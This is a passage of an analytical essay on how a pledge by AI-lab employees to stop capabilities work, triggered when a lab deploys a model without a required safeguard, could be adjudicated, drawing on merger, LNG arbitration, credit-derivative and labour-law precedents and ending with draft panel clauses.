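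In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the seller on every issue. It found that the fall in sales was too brief to be a material adverse effect (MAE), and that the buyer, Kohlberg, had broken its promise to use reasonable best efforts to obtain the loan. Quinn Emanuel, which represented the seller, quotes the court's finding that Kohlberg had "set on a course of conduct predestined to derail Debt Financing". The court therefore excused the financing condition and ordered Kohlberg to complete the purchase at the agreed price.

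Kohlberg did not have to be the only cause of the failure. But Potter Anderson's *Snow Phipps Group v KCAKE Acquisition* and other summaries of the case show that it had broken a specific duty, and Cooley (2021) describes Kohlberg's contribution to the missing loan as material. GSO had made no comparable promise to the sellers of protection on Hovnanian, and it was free to lend to the company on almost any terms.

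A lab has promised the signatories nothing either, so they could not use the doctrine against it. They could use it against one another if the pledge included a duty not to obstruct the panel. Keeping the lab's trade secrets, as the law requires, would not breach that duty. But a remedy against one signatory does little to enforce a joint promise. If a manager hid the date on which staff began using a model until the time limit had passed, a ruling against that manager would leave the other 199 signatories at work. A better pledge would suspend the time limit for all signatories if any of them obstructed the panel.

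### When silence counts as evidence

Signatories can't make the lab answer questions, but they can agree on what to conclude if it refuses. A refusal is weaker evidence if a lab with nothing to hide would often refuse too.

Suppose there is already some evidence against the lab, and the panel puts the probability that S was missing at 30%. It then asks the lab. Suppose that a lab without S would refuse to answer 80% of the time, but a lab with S would refuse only 10% of the time. After a refusal, the probability that S was missing is

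(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

If the lab's lawyers reject half of all such requests even when S is in place, the result is only 0.41, which would not meet a "more likely than not" standard, although the first figure would.

A presumption against the lab is therefore fair only if an innocent lab could easily have answered. A first refusal should still lead to "not proven". The panel could then offer to accept a bare yes or no from an evaluator who already works inside the lab. If the lab refuses that too, the panel could presume that S was missing, provided other evidence has already shown that staff were using the model and that the framework required S. The lab could defeat the presumption at any time before the ruling by letting the evaluator answer.

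Companies sometimes refuse even easy requests on principle, and the 10% and 80% in this example are guesses. A panel would have better grounds for the presumption if it had seen several labs routinely answer such requests than if it were handling the first one ever made.

### Three years before commercial operations

Venture Global, an American exporter of liquefied natural gas (LNG), delayed its trigger by waiting to declare it. The company had long-term contracts to supply Shell, BP and others from its Calcasieu Pass plant in Louisiana, starting when the plant began commercial operations, and Venture Global was responsible for declaring that date. Until then, it could sell the plant's output to anyone at the market price, which rose very high in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

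The plant exported its first cargo in March 2022. Venture Global declared the start of commercial operations on 15 April 2025 and blamed the delay on problems with the plant's energy infrastructure, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tribunal rules in favor of Venture Global in Shell contract dispute* (2025). In the buyers' view, the plant was already working and was selling their gas to others. They claimed as much as $7.4 billion, according to GIIGNL's *Venture Global wins Calcasieu Pass arbitration* (2025).

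Each buyer had its own contract and brought its own arbitration.

| Buyer | Result announced | Winner | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | August 2025 | Venture Global | It could sell cargoes on the open market before declaring commercial operations |
| BP | October 2025 | BP | Venture Global declared too late and did not act as a "reasonable and prudent operator" |
| Repsol | January 2026 | Venture Global | It acted as a "reasonable and prudent operator" in declaring when it did |

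BP was seeking more than $1 billion, and a damages hearing was expected in 2026, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *bp wins arbitration dispute against Venture Global LNG* (2025). Shell asked a New York court in November 2025 to set aside its arbitration loss (Bloomberg Law, *Shell Appeals Venture Global Arbitration Loss in US Court*, 2025). Bracewell (2026) counted two wins out of three for Venture Global when the Repsol award became public.

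The tribunals for BP and Repsol applied a standard with the same name to the same plant and reached opposite conclusions. Nobody outside the cases can say exactly why. Riviera's *Tribunal rules in favour of Venture Global* noted that the parties had not disclosed their full contracts, so the wording may have differed. The buyers may also have found different documents or called better witnesses. Arbitrators generally don't have to follow one another's awards, and since most awards are confidential, they may not see one another's reasons. "Reasonable and prudent" also leaves room for honest disagreement about how many faults a plant can have and still be ready.

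Some disagreement is likely even if every tribunal sees identical evidence. If each of three tribunals independently has an 80% chance of being right, the probability that they all agree is

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

so nearly half the time at least one buyer would get a different answer from the others.

Separate rulings are workable for companies, since Shell can receive its gas even if BP loses, but they would not work for signatories, because a stoppage by a third of them might achieve very little. The pledge should provide for one determination that covers all signatories at the lab concerned, much as a Determinations Committee's ruling binds the whole credit default swap market. A single mistake would then affect all of them, which is a good reason to spend money on a careful panel.

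Another possible lesson from the gas contracts is to set a latest date. A contract could say that long-term deliveries begin when the seller declares the plant ready or 18 months after the first cargo, whichever comes first. An independent engineer could extend the date if the plant really was faulty. The seller would still choose the day, but could not postpone it for years. Bracewell (2025) reports that the Shell dispute has already led LNG companies to tighten their terms.

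### Microsoft, OpenAI and the declaration of AGI

The best-known trigger in the AI industry also depended on a declaration. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and some of those rights would end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. Originally, OpenAI's board could decide when that had happened. OpenAI could therefore reduce its obligations to Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI, even though nobody knew how to measure it.

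According to the announcement Willison quotes, in October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

An independent panel protects Microsoft against a premature declaration by OpenAI but does much less about a late one, because the panel was to start work only after OpenAI made a declaration. The 2030 date partly addressed this, since the research rights would end then even if OpenAI had declared nothing.

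Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they agreed new terms. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Those payments no longer depend on whether AGI has been reached. The panel does not appear to have ruled on anything before the terms changed.

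Fixed dates suited two companies that mainly wanted to know who would be paid and for how long. A pledge can't replace its triggering event with a date in the same way, because a promise to stop work on 1 January 2030 whatever the lab has done would be a different promise, and probably one that few people would sign.

What a pledge can borrow is the time limit on the declaration. In the example pledge, the lab's framework might require S only once the lab has concluded that a model has some dangerous capability. If the lab never reaches a conclusion, the requirement never applies. Signatories would have been in a similar position in July 2026, waiting for OpenAI to confirm whether its models had crossed the "critical" threshold. The pledge could therefore say:

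> If the lab has not decided whether its framework requires S within 30 days of the panel's written request, the panel will decide.

An automatic rule that treats the framework as requiring S on the 31st day would put more pressure on the lab, but it could also stop two hundred people from working because a difficult safety test took six weeks. Letting the panel decide avoids that, though the panel may have only published test results and an evaluator's answers as evidence, and may have to return "not proven". The lab could also decide within the 30 days that the model was safe. The pledge should let the panel review that conclusion if an outside evaluator disputes it, because otherwise the lab could prevent the trigger by declaring the model safe.

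## What happens when a party acts on a disputed trigger

Venture Global sold gas on the open market for three years before any tribunal ruled on whether it was entitled to, and then lost to BP. Anyone who acts on a disputed trigger takes a similar risk. A buyer that refuses to complete a purchase, or a supplier that stops deliveries, is breaking the contract unless the trigger has occurred.

Good faith is an unreliable defence. In *Federal Commerce v Molena Alpha* (1978), shipowners took legal advice before threatening to withhold documents that their customers needed. The advice was wrong, and the House of Lords held that the threat entitled the customers to end the contracts. Two years later, in *Woodar v Wimpey*, a buyer of land wrongly relied on a termination clause, and the Lords decided by three to two that this was not serious enough to count as abandoning the contract.

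### Hexion's plan to escape

According to the court's opinion, reproduced in Huntsman's *Form 8-K* (2008), Hexion failed to show that Huntsman had suffered an MAE and also had to answer for how it had tried to get out of the deal. Hexion had agreed to pay $28 a share, or about $10.6 billion including debt. Huntsman already had a signed agreement with another bidder, so it could insist on strict terms. Under those terms, Hexion could not withdraw merely because its loan fell through, and it would owe $325 million for most breaches and unlimited damages for a "knowing and intentional" one.

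Apollo, the private equity firm that owned 92% of Hexion, had expected a return of 27% to 32% on the investment. After Huntsman's poor first quarter in 2008, the return in one of Apollo's models was 11% to 18%. Apollo met its lawyers on 9 May to discuss a material adverse effect (MAE). Apollo and its lawyers then turned to a different argument, that the combined company would be insolvent. The banks would not lend without a certificate of solvency, so an expert opinion that the company would be insolvent could stop the loan.

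Hexion obtained that opinion after changing the assumptions in its financial model without consulting Huntsman. It published the opinion and sued. But it had promised to use reasonable best efforts to get the loan, and to tell Huntsman within two business days if it stopped believing that the loan was available. The judge, Stephen Lamb, held that Hexion's failure to notify Huntsman in early June was by itself a knowing and intentional breach.

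Hexion argued that it would lose the $325 million limit on what it owed only if it knew it was breaking the contract and meant to do so. Lamb held that a deliberate act that breaks the contract is enough, even if the party had another purpose. The limit therefore did not apply, and he ordered Hexion to carry out all its obligations except the final closing. If Hexion had honestly tried to get the loan and failed, it would have owed no more than $325 million.

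The lawsuit also disrupted the sale of some of Hexion's own businesses, which Hexion had to sell for the merger to go ahead. The three highest bidders, whose bids had averaged more than $375 million, withdrew after Hexion sued, and it was left negotiating with a bidder that had started at $160 million. The merger never closed, and that December Hexion and Apollo agreed to a settlement worth $1 billion.

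Fresenius was more careful with Akorn. *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius* (Slack and Glasser, 2018) reports that Fresenius investigated the whistleblower's allegations, warned Akorn and offered to extend the deadline, but Akorn declined the extension. Meanwhile, Fresenius kept working towards regulatory approval. It briefly pursued a slower route, which was a technical breach, but the court found the breach immaterial because Fresenius soon changed course.

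Signatories would do well to copy that sequence. An engineer who thinks safeguard S is missing should tell the lab and the panel, and keep working until the panel decides. If the engineer walks out on the first day, the lab may dismiss them before the decision, and the panel can't reinstate them even if it finds they were right.

### Losing on the trigger and winning anyway

The buyer of 15 hotels in *AB Stable v. MAPS* lost its argument that the pandemic was an MAE, but it did not have to complete the $5.8 billion purchase because the seller had broken a promise to run the business only in the ordinary course, "consistent with past practice". When the pandemic came, the seller closed two hotels, cut services severely at the others, and laid off or furloughed more than 5,000 people.

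The seller argued that any sensible hotel company would have done the same. The judge instead compared the seller's conduct with its own past practice, because the contract set that standard. The seller should have asked for the buyer's consent before making the changes. It had to return a deposit of about $582 million, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021.

The MAE clause divided the risk of bad events between the parties, while the conduct promise let the buyer rely on getting the business it had agreed to buy. The conduct promise was also easier to enforce, because the buyer had to prove only what the seller had done and didn't need to forecast earnings.

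A pledge could likewise include a second trigger that is easier to prove, such as a lab's false certification that S was in place. But the hotel case shows the risk of judging a lab's conduct against its usual practice. If the pledge required a lab to follow its "usual release procedure", a sensible change in an emergency could trigger a stoppage.

### Bargaining after bad news

Most companies don't take these disputes to judgment. In *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics*, Denis and Macias (2013) studied 755 acquisitions from 1998 to 2005, following each from announcement to completion. In Analysis Group's *Risk Allocation and Material Adverse Events in Merger Deals*, Denis says that about 9% of them, or roughly 68, suffered a material adverse event, such as an industry shock, false accounts or a change in regulation.

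Such events were the underlying cause of 69% of terminations and 80% of renegotiations. An earlier version of the paper by Denis and Macias gave lower figures, more than 50% and 60%, so the percentages probably depend on how the researchers chose the deals or classified the events. Buyers negotiated an average price cut of 15% after such an event. For deals disrupted by the pandemic, Denis later put the average at 10.1%.

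The 69% is a share of the deals that ended, so it does not measure a buyer's chance of getting out of a deal after bad news. A company can suffer a serious setback and still sell at the agreed price. Events also did not have to meet the legal test to be counted, since the sample ended 13 years before the Akorn ruling.

The price cuts don't show who was right either. Suppose the company has lost value *L* since signing, the buyer has a probability *p* of winning in court, and a trial would cost the buyer *b* and the seller *s*. If both sides agree on these numbers, both prefer a settlement when

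*pL* − *b* < price cut < *pL* + *s*

If trials cost little, a 15% price cut could mean that the company lost 20% of its value and the buyer had a 75% chance of winning, or that the company lost 60% and the buyer had a 25% chance. Even a buyer with no chance of winning could get a cut of up to *s*, because the seller would pay something to avoid a trial.

The luxury group LVMH's purchase of the jeweller Tiffany shows how little a settlement reveals. Tiffany closed most of its stores in March 2020, and its first-quarter revenue fell by 45%. Harvard Law School's *LVMH's Bid for Tiffany & Co* (2022) says LVMH was also angry that Tiffany kept paying $70 million a quarter in dividends while most of its peers had suspended theirs. In September LVMH tried to withdraw from the deal, and Tiffany sued.

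When it countersued, LVMH (2020) pointed out that its contract with Tiffany had no carve-out for pandemics, an argument the hotel buyer lacked. According to Fortune (2020), LVMH also blamed Tiffany's management and a French government request to delay the closing. Tiffany's chairman called the arguments specious and an attempt to avoid paying the agreed price. Under the MAE test, LVMH would have had to show that the damage would last for years, which was hard to do after two quarters of a pandemic.

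The companies settled on 29 October, so no court ruled on any of this. LVMH (2020) announced a new price of $131.50 a share, 2.6% below the original $135. The cut was worth about $425 million (Rascouet and Bhasin, 2020, *LVMH could be nearing a deal to revive its bid for Tiffany*). LVMH also accepted fewer conditions on closing and agreed that Tiffany's next dividend would go ahead. The small cut may mean that both sides thought LVMH would lose, that they expected Tiffany to recover quickly, or that LVMH still wanted the company.

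A lawsuit can be worth bringing for its effect on negotiations, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) observed about Tiffany's suit. The wording of the contract affects those negotiations even if no judge reads it. Denis and Macias found that deals with more carve-outs had lower initial offers and fewer terminations and renegotiations. Lee and Yerramilli (2025), in *Specific Performance, Deal Tightness, and Merger Dynamics*, found that deals were more likely to complete when the contract bound the buyer more tightly. These are correlations, and a buyer who is already confident about a deal may be more willing to accept strict terms.

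A lab facing a stoppage would probably try to bargain too. It might offer to install S within a week and let an outside evaluator check it, if everybody stays at work. That could do more for safety than three months of absence. But the example pledge gives nobody authority to accept for the group, so the lab could instead offer bonuses to the 20 people it can least spare. Drafters could let signatories accept a remedy in place of the stoppage by a two-thirds vote, and require that everyone be told of any private offers.

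### Making a decision final

Parties that expect to disagree can decide in advance how hard it should be to reopen a ruling. They can appeal a court judgment, which corrects some mistakes but delays the answer. Arbitration can be much more final. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias, serious misconduct or a decision outside the arbitrators' powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about the contract. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the parties can't add grounds by agreement.

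English law also allows an appeal on a point of law unless the parties have excluded it. Leaving that right in place can keep the parties uncertain for years. In *RTI v MUR*, the answer changed at every level and took six years to settle.

Companies often leave narrow technical questions to expert determination, in which a named expert, such as an accountant or an engineer, gives a binding answer and need not hold a hearing. The answer usually stands even if it is wrong, although some contracts allow a challenge for "manifest error". The answer isn't binding if the expert addressed a different question or departed from the instructions.

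In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), an inspector measured the density of a cargo of fuel with a more modern and more accurate test than the one named in the contract. The Court of Appeal still held that the result was not binding, because the parties had agreed to accept the outcome of the named test. A pledge that asks an evaluator whether S is working should therefore name the test or expressly let the evaluator choose it.

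| Procedure | Whom it binds | How a loser can challenge it | Can a loser sue the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | The parties | Appeal | No |
| Arbitration | The parties | Bias, fraud, misconduct or excess of powers; in England, sometimes a point of law | Generally not; in England, only for bad faith |
| Expert determination | The parties | Fraud, departure from instructions or, in some contracts, manifest error | Often yes, unless the contract prevents it |
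| DC decision | Everyone with a standard swap on the borrower | No appeal from a supermajority; review only if the vote falls short | Only for fraud or wilful misconduct, under the standard terms |

An expert would be well suited to deciding individual items on the pledge's checklist, such as whether S was running on 1 March. The panel's job is closer to arbitration, since it hears both sides and applies disputed wording. The pledge should allow the panel to correct an obvious slip, such as a wrong date, within a few days. If the pledge also gave a general right of appeal, an appeal could easily last longer than a three-month stoppage.

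### Protecting the people who decide

The risk of being sued, shown in the last column of the table, affects who will agree to serve. Judges have immunity so that they can decide against rich and angry litigants without fear of being sued, and arbitrators have similar protection. Experts have less. In *Arenson v Casson Beckman* (1975), the House of Lords held that an accountant who valued shares for a buyer and a seller could be liable for negligence. Experts therefore commonly ask the parties to give up the right to sue and to provide an indemnity, a promise to cover the expert's costs if someone sues anyway.

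Signatories could give a pledge panel the same promises, but only in a binding agreement. If the pledge is merely a statement of intent, any protection it offers the panel may be worthless. A short separate contract between the signatories and the panel members would avoid this problem.

The lab is a greater danger because it would not have signed either document. If the panel announces that the lab broke its own safety rules, the lab could sue for defamation. Publishing its evidence and reasoning would strengthen the panel's position, since American law broadly protects opinions based on disclosed facts. California also lets defendants ask a court to dismiss weak claims over public speech early and to award their legal fees. But a retired judge would still want insurance, and the $96,000 fund proposed earlier includes no money for it.

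### Whether a pledge is a contract

An exchange of promises is normally enough to form a contract if the terms are definite and the parties mean to be legally bound. Two hundred signatories could therefore form one by each promising to stop work in return for the others' promises. But the example pledge begins "I will stop" and never mentions anyone else's promise, so a court might read it as 200 separate declarations.

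Even with better wording, a signatory would struggle to get a useful remedy. If 199 people stop and one keeps working, the 199 lose three months' pay, but they would have lost it even if the last person had stopped. They would therefore find it hard to prove that the breach cost them money. The pledge could set a fine of $50,000, but Lamb noted in Hexion that contract damages exist to compensate, and that courts will not enforce a penalty.

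Courts also don't order people to do a job. American judges refuse partly because such an order would resemble forced labour, and a British statute forbids orders that compel an employee to work. But courts do sometimes forbid people to work elsewhere. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court would not order an opera singer to perform at one theatre, but it stopped her from singing at a rival one because she had promised not to.

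A signatory's promise to stop capabilities work resembles the singer's promise to stay away from the rival theatre. But the theatre owner was protecting a business, whereas the other signatories would be asking a judge to make a colleague disobey an employer because of a disagreement over AI safety. No court appears to have made such an order, and it is hard to imagine one doing so.

California law adds an obstacle because it voids, with narrow exceptions, any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. A signatory who leaves a lab and takes a capabilities job elsewhere within three months could probably rely on that rule.

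### When American law protects a stoppage

The National Labor Relations Act can protect employees in the United States who stop work together, even if they have no union, because it covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Seven workers walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962) the Supreme Court held that the company had broken the law by firing them.

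Those workers were complaining about their own working conditions. The example pledge is about whether a product is safe, which gives employees a much weaker claim to legal protection. In a 1953 case the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but didn't mention their labour dispute with it. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the patients.

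Signatories would have a better case if the missing safeguard affected them as employees, for example because the model could read their private files or because managers had told them to do illegal work. California's whistleblower statute also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but it may not cover someone who stops work on every model. A complaint about working conditions would look like an afterthought if the pledge mentioned only the lab's safety framework.

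The federal Act excludes supervisors, who are people with authority to use independent judgment in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or responsibly directing others. Leading a research team doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor, since a senior engineer may give technical advice without power over anyone's job. The courts also exclude managers who set company policy. A lab could therefore discipline some of the most influential signatories for joining a stoppage that was lawful for their teams.

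How people stop work also affects their legal protection. The May 2026 proposal would let signatories come to work and do only safety research, but American law generally does not protect employees who accept their pay while refusing part of the job. A complete walkout is legally safer if its purpose is protected. Signatories who want to keep doing safety research should ask the lab to reassign them, and leave altogether if it refuses.

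Even a protected striker can lose the job in practice. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been able to hire permanent replacements during an ordinary strike. The striker legally remains an employee, with a claim to a suitable vacancy later. If the employer's unfair labour practice caused the strike, it has to take the strikers back. Taking part in a strike does not by itself end a worker's H-1B status, but dismissal starts the 60-day grace period.

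Strikers must also take reasonable precautions against sudden damage. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), drivers walked out while their trucks were full of wet concrete, and the US Supreme Court let the company's claim for damages proceed. An engineer who abandons a live security monitor might face a similar claim. The pledge should allow 48 hours for a handover, which would also be safer when the model is dangerous.

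### How British law differs

Going on strike in the UK normally breaches the employment contract, even when the strike is lawful. The law protects the organisers from claims for causing those breaches if the dispute is "wholly or mainly" about matters such as pay, working conditions or the allocation of work. The union must also hold a ballot and give the employer notice.

A strike over a missing model safeguard might not qualify as a trade dispute. In *Mercury v Scott-Garner* (1983), telecoms engineers refused to connect a private competitor to the public network. Their union said that jobs were at risk, but the Court of Appeal thought the union was mainly opposing government policy. Signatories in London would face the same argument if they signed a pledge about AI risk and talked about jobs only afterward.

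The special protection against dismissal for striking applies only if the organisers have that legal shield. It used to last 12 weeks, about a week less than the stoppage in the example pledge, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the limit. Refusing only part of the job is risky in Britain too. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council officer refused to answer enquiries from councillors but did the rest of his work. The council had said it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed him no pay for the period.

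British law is more generous about immediate danger. It protects an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef walked out after refusing to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public. An engineer might use this rule to refuse to work on a model that could escape that afternoon. Justifying a three-month refusal would be much harder, especially once the lab had installed the safeguard.

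### A determination that nobody can enforce

Courts probably won't enforce the pledge, but a ruling on whether its trigger has occurred might still work by coordinating people who already want to act. An engineer who is willing to stop if 100 colleagues do may not know what the others think of the evidence. A public ruling gives everyone the same answer and the same date. Nobody has to threaten the signatories, because each prefers stopping together to carrying on.

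The other view is that people sign when it requires no sacrifice, then find reasons to stay when they are supposed to quit. A signatory whose shares are about to vest has a strong reason to decide that the panel made a mistake. Someone with a work visa and children at a local school may be unable to quit even if they don't think the panel was wrong.

Both can be true of the same group. Suppose that 120 of the 200 signatories will stop if at least 100 colleagues do, 60 will stop if at least 150 do, and 20 have changed their minds. After the ruling, the 120 can stop together, because each can count on 119 others. But if 30 of them learn that their shares vest next month and drop out, the remaining 90 no longer have 100 colleagues to join, so a modest rise in the cost to a few people means that nobody stops.

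The best evidence that employees can coordinate is the non-binding OpenAI letter of November 2023, which nearly all the staff signed within days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they never had to leave. The early CDS auctions also worked even though firms had not agreed to them in advance, but the firms that joined wanted to settle their trades and did not lose their income by taking part.

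There is less evidence on whether employees will act at their own expense, and it is less encouraging. Jacob Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic, but that was one person's decision. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to the protest's organisers. The Dragonfly strike fund shows that colleagues will help cover lost pay, but the $215,000 given or promised would replace three months' pay for only two of the 200 signatories.

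No group of lab employees appears to have stopped work for months because of a ruling about a safety rule, so nobody has tested the example pledge's central assumption. On the available evidence, a non-binding determination could probably get people to stop work for a day or a week. To stop for three months, the signatories would need money set aside before the ruling, and the drafters would need to know how many could afford to leave. The drafters could anonymously survey the signatories, asking each how many colleagues would have to stop before they did, and how many would have to stop before someone with shares about to vest did.

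## One pledge decided under three procedures

Suppose 200 employees of a lab have signed the example pledge, and the lab's framework requires safeguard S for its new model. On 1 March the lab starts using the model internally. On 20 March two news outlets report that S was missing. The lab replies that S was "substantially in place" and that an urgent security threat required early use. Engineers finish S on 10 April.

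In its reply, the lab concedes that staff were already using the model, which outsiders would have struggled to prove. The two halves of the reply are also in tension, because a lab with S in place would not need an emergency to justify starting. A lawyer can still argue both, but how much each argument helps depends on the procedure.

### A vote of seven to four

On Monday 22 March 2027, a signatory asks whether the lab started using the model before S was in place. A DC-style committee first checks the evidence. Two news reports are enough, and the lab's own reply would also count. The event happened 21 days earlier, within the 60-day look-back period.

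If a member agrees by 4 p.m. to take up a question, ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) require a committee for the Americas to meet at 11 the next morning. The committee must vote by the second business day after that meeting, unless a supermajority agrees to wait. Here it would meet on Tuesday 23 March and vote on Thursday 25 March.

The secretary could split the question into the three lines of the checklist. Everybody would probably agree that the lab was using the model and that its framework required S, so the members would only have to decide whether S was "in place". Suppose there are eleven voters, a realistic number because DC Administration Services listed eleven for four of the five regions in April 2026. Seven think that a safeguard with a part missing is not in place, and four think that "substantially" in place is enough. Seven votes are two short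 of a supermajority, so the question goes to three outside reviewers.

If the committee has chosen the reviewers by Monday 29 March, then under the timetable of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, written arguments would follow on 7 April and the decision on 14 April, ignoring public holidays. The reviewers would probably answer "yes". The pledge's wording is "before S is in place", without the word "substantially", and it has no exception for emergencies, so the threat is irrelevant.

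By then S has been complete for four days, but that doesn't change the answer, because the reviewers may consider only what was available on 25 March. However, the engineers' record of what they installed in April might show what was missing in March. If a majority of the committee thought so, the committee could take the question back on 12 April and vote again by 15 April. If the vote fell short again, the reviewers would have two business days left, and they would answer on 19 April.

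With a simple majority, the committee would have decided on 25 March, while S was still missing and a stoppage could have pushed the lab to finish it. The 80% threshold delays the decision by at least 20 days here. The committee could also take much longer than its timetable allows, and at the pace of the Ardagh case it would decide at the end of May.

### Forty days as a material adverse effect

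To use an MAE-style test, the drafters would have to add a condition to the pledge so that signatories stop work only if the lapse had a material adverse effect on safety. The signatories would then have to prove that the lapse happened and that it was serious and lasting.

The signatories would probably lose on duration. A 40-day gap with a definite end looks more like IBP's bad winter than the lasting decline that Laster found at Akorn. To prove seriousness, they would need to know who could use the model, what the missing part of S was supposed to prevent and whether anything went wrong. Two news articles are unlikely to cover all of this, and the logs belong to the lab. The likely answer is that the trigger did not occur, even if everyone accepts that the lab broke its own rule.

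A lower threshold would give them a better chance. Fresenius also won because Akorn had failed to comply with its obligations "in all material respects", as Cooley reported. Laster read that phrase as excluding trivial breaches, so Fresenius did not have to show years of damage on this point. Under the same wording, "substantially in place" would be a real defence for the lab, and the panel would have to find out what was missing. The lab should win if the missing piece was a reporting dashboard, but not if it was the filter that kept the model off the open internet.

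The test is also slow. Even at the pace of the Akorn trial, which *Analyzing Akorn* (Bookout and Micheletti, 2018) describes as expedited, judgment would come on 31 August. An appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court as quick as Akorn's would end on 6 November, almost seven months after the lab finished S.

### The security threat as an excuse

In a force majeure dispute, the panel would take it as given that S was missing, and the lab would have to prove it had a good enough reason.

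The panel would first consider whether the threat caused the early launch, by checking the lab's earlier launch plans. If managers brought the date forward the day after they learned of an attack, the threat was probably the cause.

The next question is whether the lab could have finished S in time. The engineers needed 40 more days, so they could not have finished in the few days after a threat appeared. That helps the lab only if it did not cause the delay itself, for instance by moving the S team to another project in January. An older model with its safeguards in place might also have dealt with the threat.

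Notice is the lab's weakest point. The lab first mentioned the threat at least 19 days after it started using the model, and only because journalists had written about S. A strict notice clause like the one in *ADM v Inerco* would defeat the excuse on that ground alone, though looser wording, such as "without delay" in *Bremer*, might not. Because a lab under attack can have a good reason to keep quiet in public, strict notice is fair only if the lab can give it in confidence, perhaps to an evaluator who already works there.

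Even a genuine emergency may not cover the whole period. If a software patch ended the threat on 12 March, the lab kept using the model without S for 29 days after the emergency ended.

On the facts so far, the excuse fails because the lab has asserted a threat but produced no records, so the stoppage would go ahead. A supplier can declare force majeure the same day, but a court may take years to test the claim, as happened with Pioneer.

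| Procedure | Question asked | Decisive evidence | Likely answer | Delay after 22 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-style | Did the lab start before S was in place? | Two news reports and the lab's reply | Trigger occurred | 23 days at best; about ten weeks at Ardagh's pace |
| MAE-style | Was the lapse serious and lasting? | Who had access, what was missing and for how long | Trigger did not occur | 162 days, or 229 with an appeal |
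| Force majeure | Did the threat force the lab to start without S? | Launch plans, the date of the threat, the lab's notice | Excuse fails, so the trigger stands | None for the lab's own declaration; possibly years in court |

### Changing one fact at a time

Without the press reports, the lab would have had nothing to reply to, and the committee would have no evidence. The committee could start deliberating only if somebody supplied publishable proof by 30 April, when the 60-day look-back ends. A court could still hear the case, because a signatory could sue based on an insider's letter and then demand the logs, but the answer under the MAE test would probably still be "no". The lab would need its excuse only if somebody proved the breach.

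Suppose that the news reports appear but the lab never completes S. The committee's answer and its date stay the same, because nobody knows on 25 March that S will never arrive, and the reviewers are not allowed to consider anything later. The MAE answer could change because the gap is now permanent, but the signatories must still show that the missing part mattered. The excuse becomes even weaker, because emergencies rarely last indefinitely.

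If the lab instead admits that S was missing but still blames the threat, the four dissenters lose their grounds for dissent, and the committee votes "yes" on 25 March without needing the reviewers. The admission matters much less under an MAE test, because a lab can concede a breach and deny that it was serious. The force majeure answer does not change, since that inquiry already assumes a breach.

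| Changed fact | DC-style | MAE-style | Force majeure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trigger occurred, 14 April | Did not occur | Excuse fails |
| No press report | **No decision** | Did not occur | **Not reached unless someone proves the breach** |
| S never completed | Trigger occurred, 14 April | **May have occurred** | Excuse fails |
| Lab admits the breach | Trigger occurred, **25 March** | Did not occur | Excuse fails |

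The committee's dependence on published evidence is the most worrying result in the table. The lab's conduct is the same whether or not the press reports exist, but without those reports the signatories get no answer.

### A draft procedure

The following clauses start from the committee's narrow question, let the panel gather evidence as Fresenius did, and deal with the emergency last. They are written for a pledge in which the signatories have already agreed to accept the panel's answer.

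1. Any signatory, any current or former employee of the lab, or any outside researcher may send the panel's lawyer a question about a named date. They must send it within 30 days of learning of the event and within a year of the event itself. The panel considers the question if any one member agrees. *Adapted from the DC rules, with more people allowed to ask and a longer time limit.*
2. A question may concern an event that has already ended. *Copied from the DC rules.*
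3. Three paid members with no shares in any lab, appointed before any question arises, decide by simple majority. They receive the same fee whatever they decide. *Adapted from external review.*
4. The panel may begin its enquiries on the basis of one anonymous letter. It finds that the trigger has occurred only if it is more likely than not that the lab started using the model internally, that the framework required S, and that any part of S was missing. It puts these points to the lab and to an evaluator who works there, and gives them seven days to answer. *Adapted from the Akorn case.*
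5. An early start does not count if the lab proves that a security emergency forced it to use this model, and that it told the evaluator within 48 hours of starting. The excuse covers only the people and the days that the emergency required. *Adapted from force majeure clauses.*
6. Each side may submit one argument of up to 20 pages. Within 21 days of accepting the question, the panel publishes "yes", "no" or "not proven", with its reasons and any dissent. If it misses the deadline or ties, the answer is "not proven". *Adapted from external review.*
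7. The panel may reopen a decided question only if it learns of information that it did not have before. *Copied from the DC rules.*
8. If the answer is "yes", the signatories stop capabilities work seven days later, for three months. If the evaluator confirms that S is now in place, they stop for as long as the lab used the model without it, but for at least 30 days and no more than three months. *New.*

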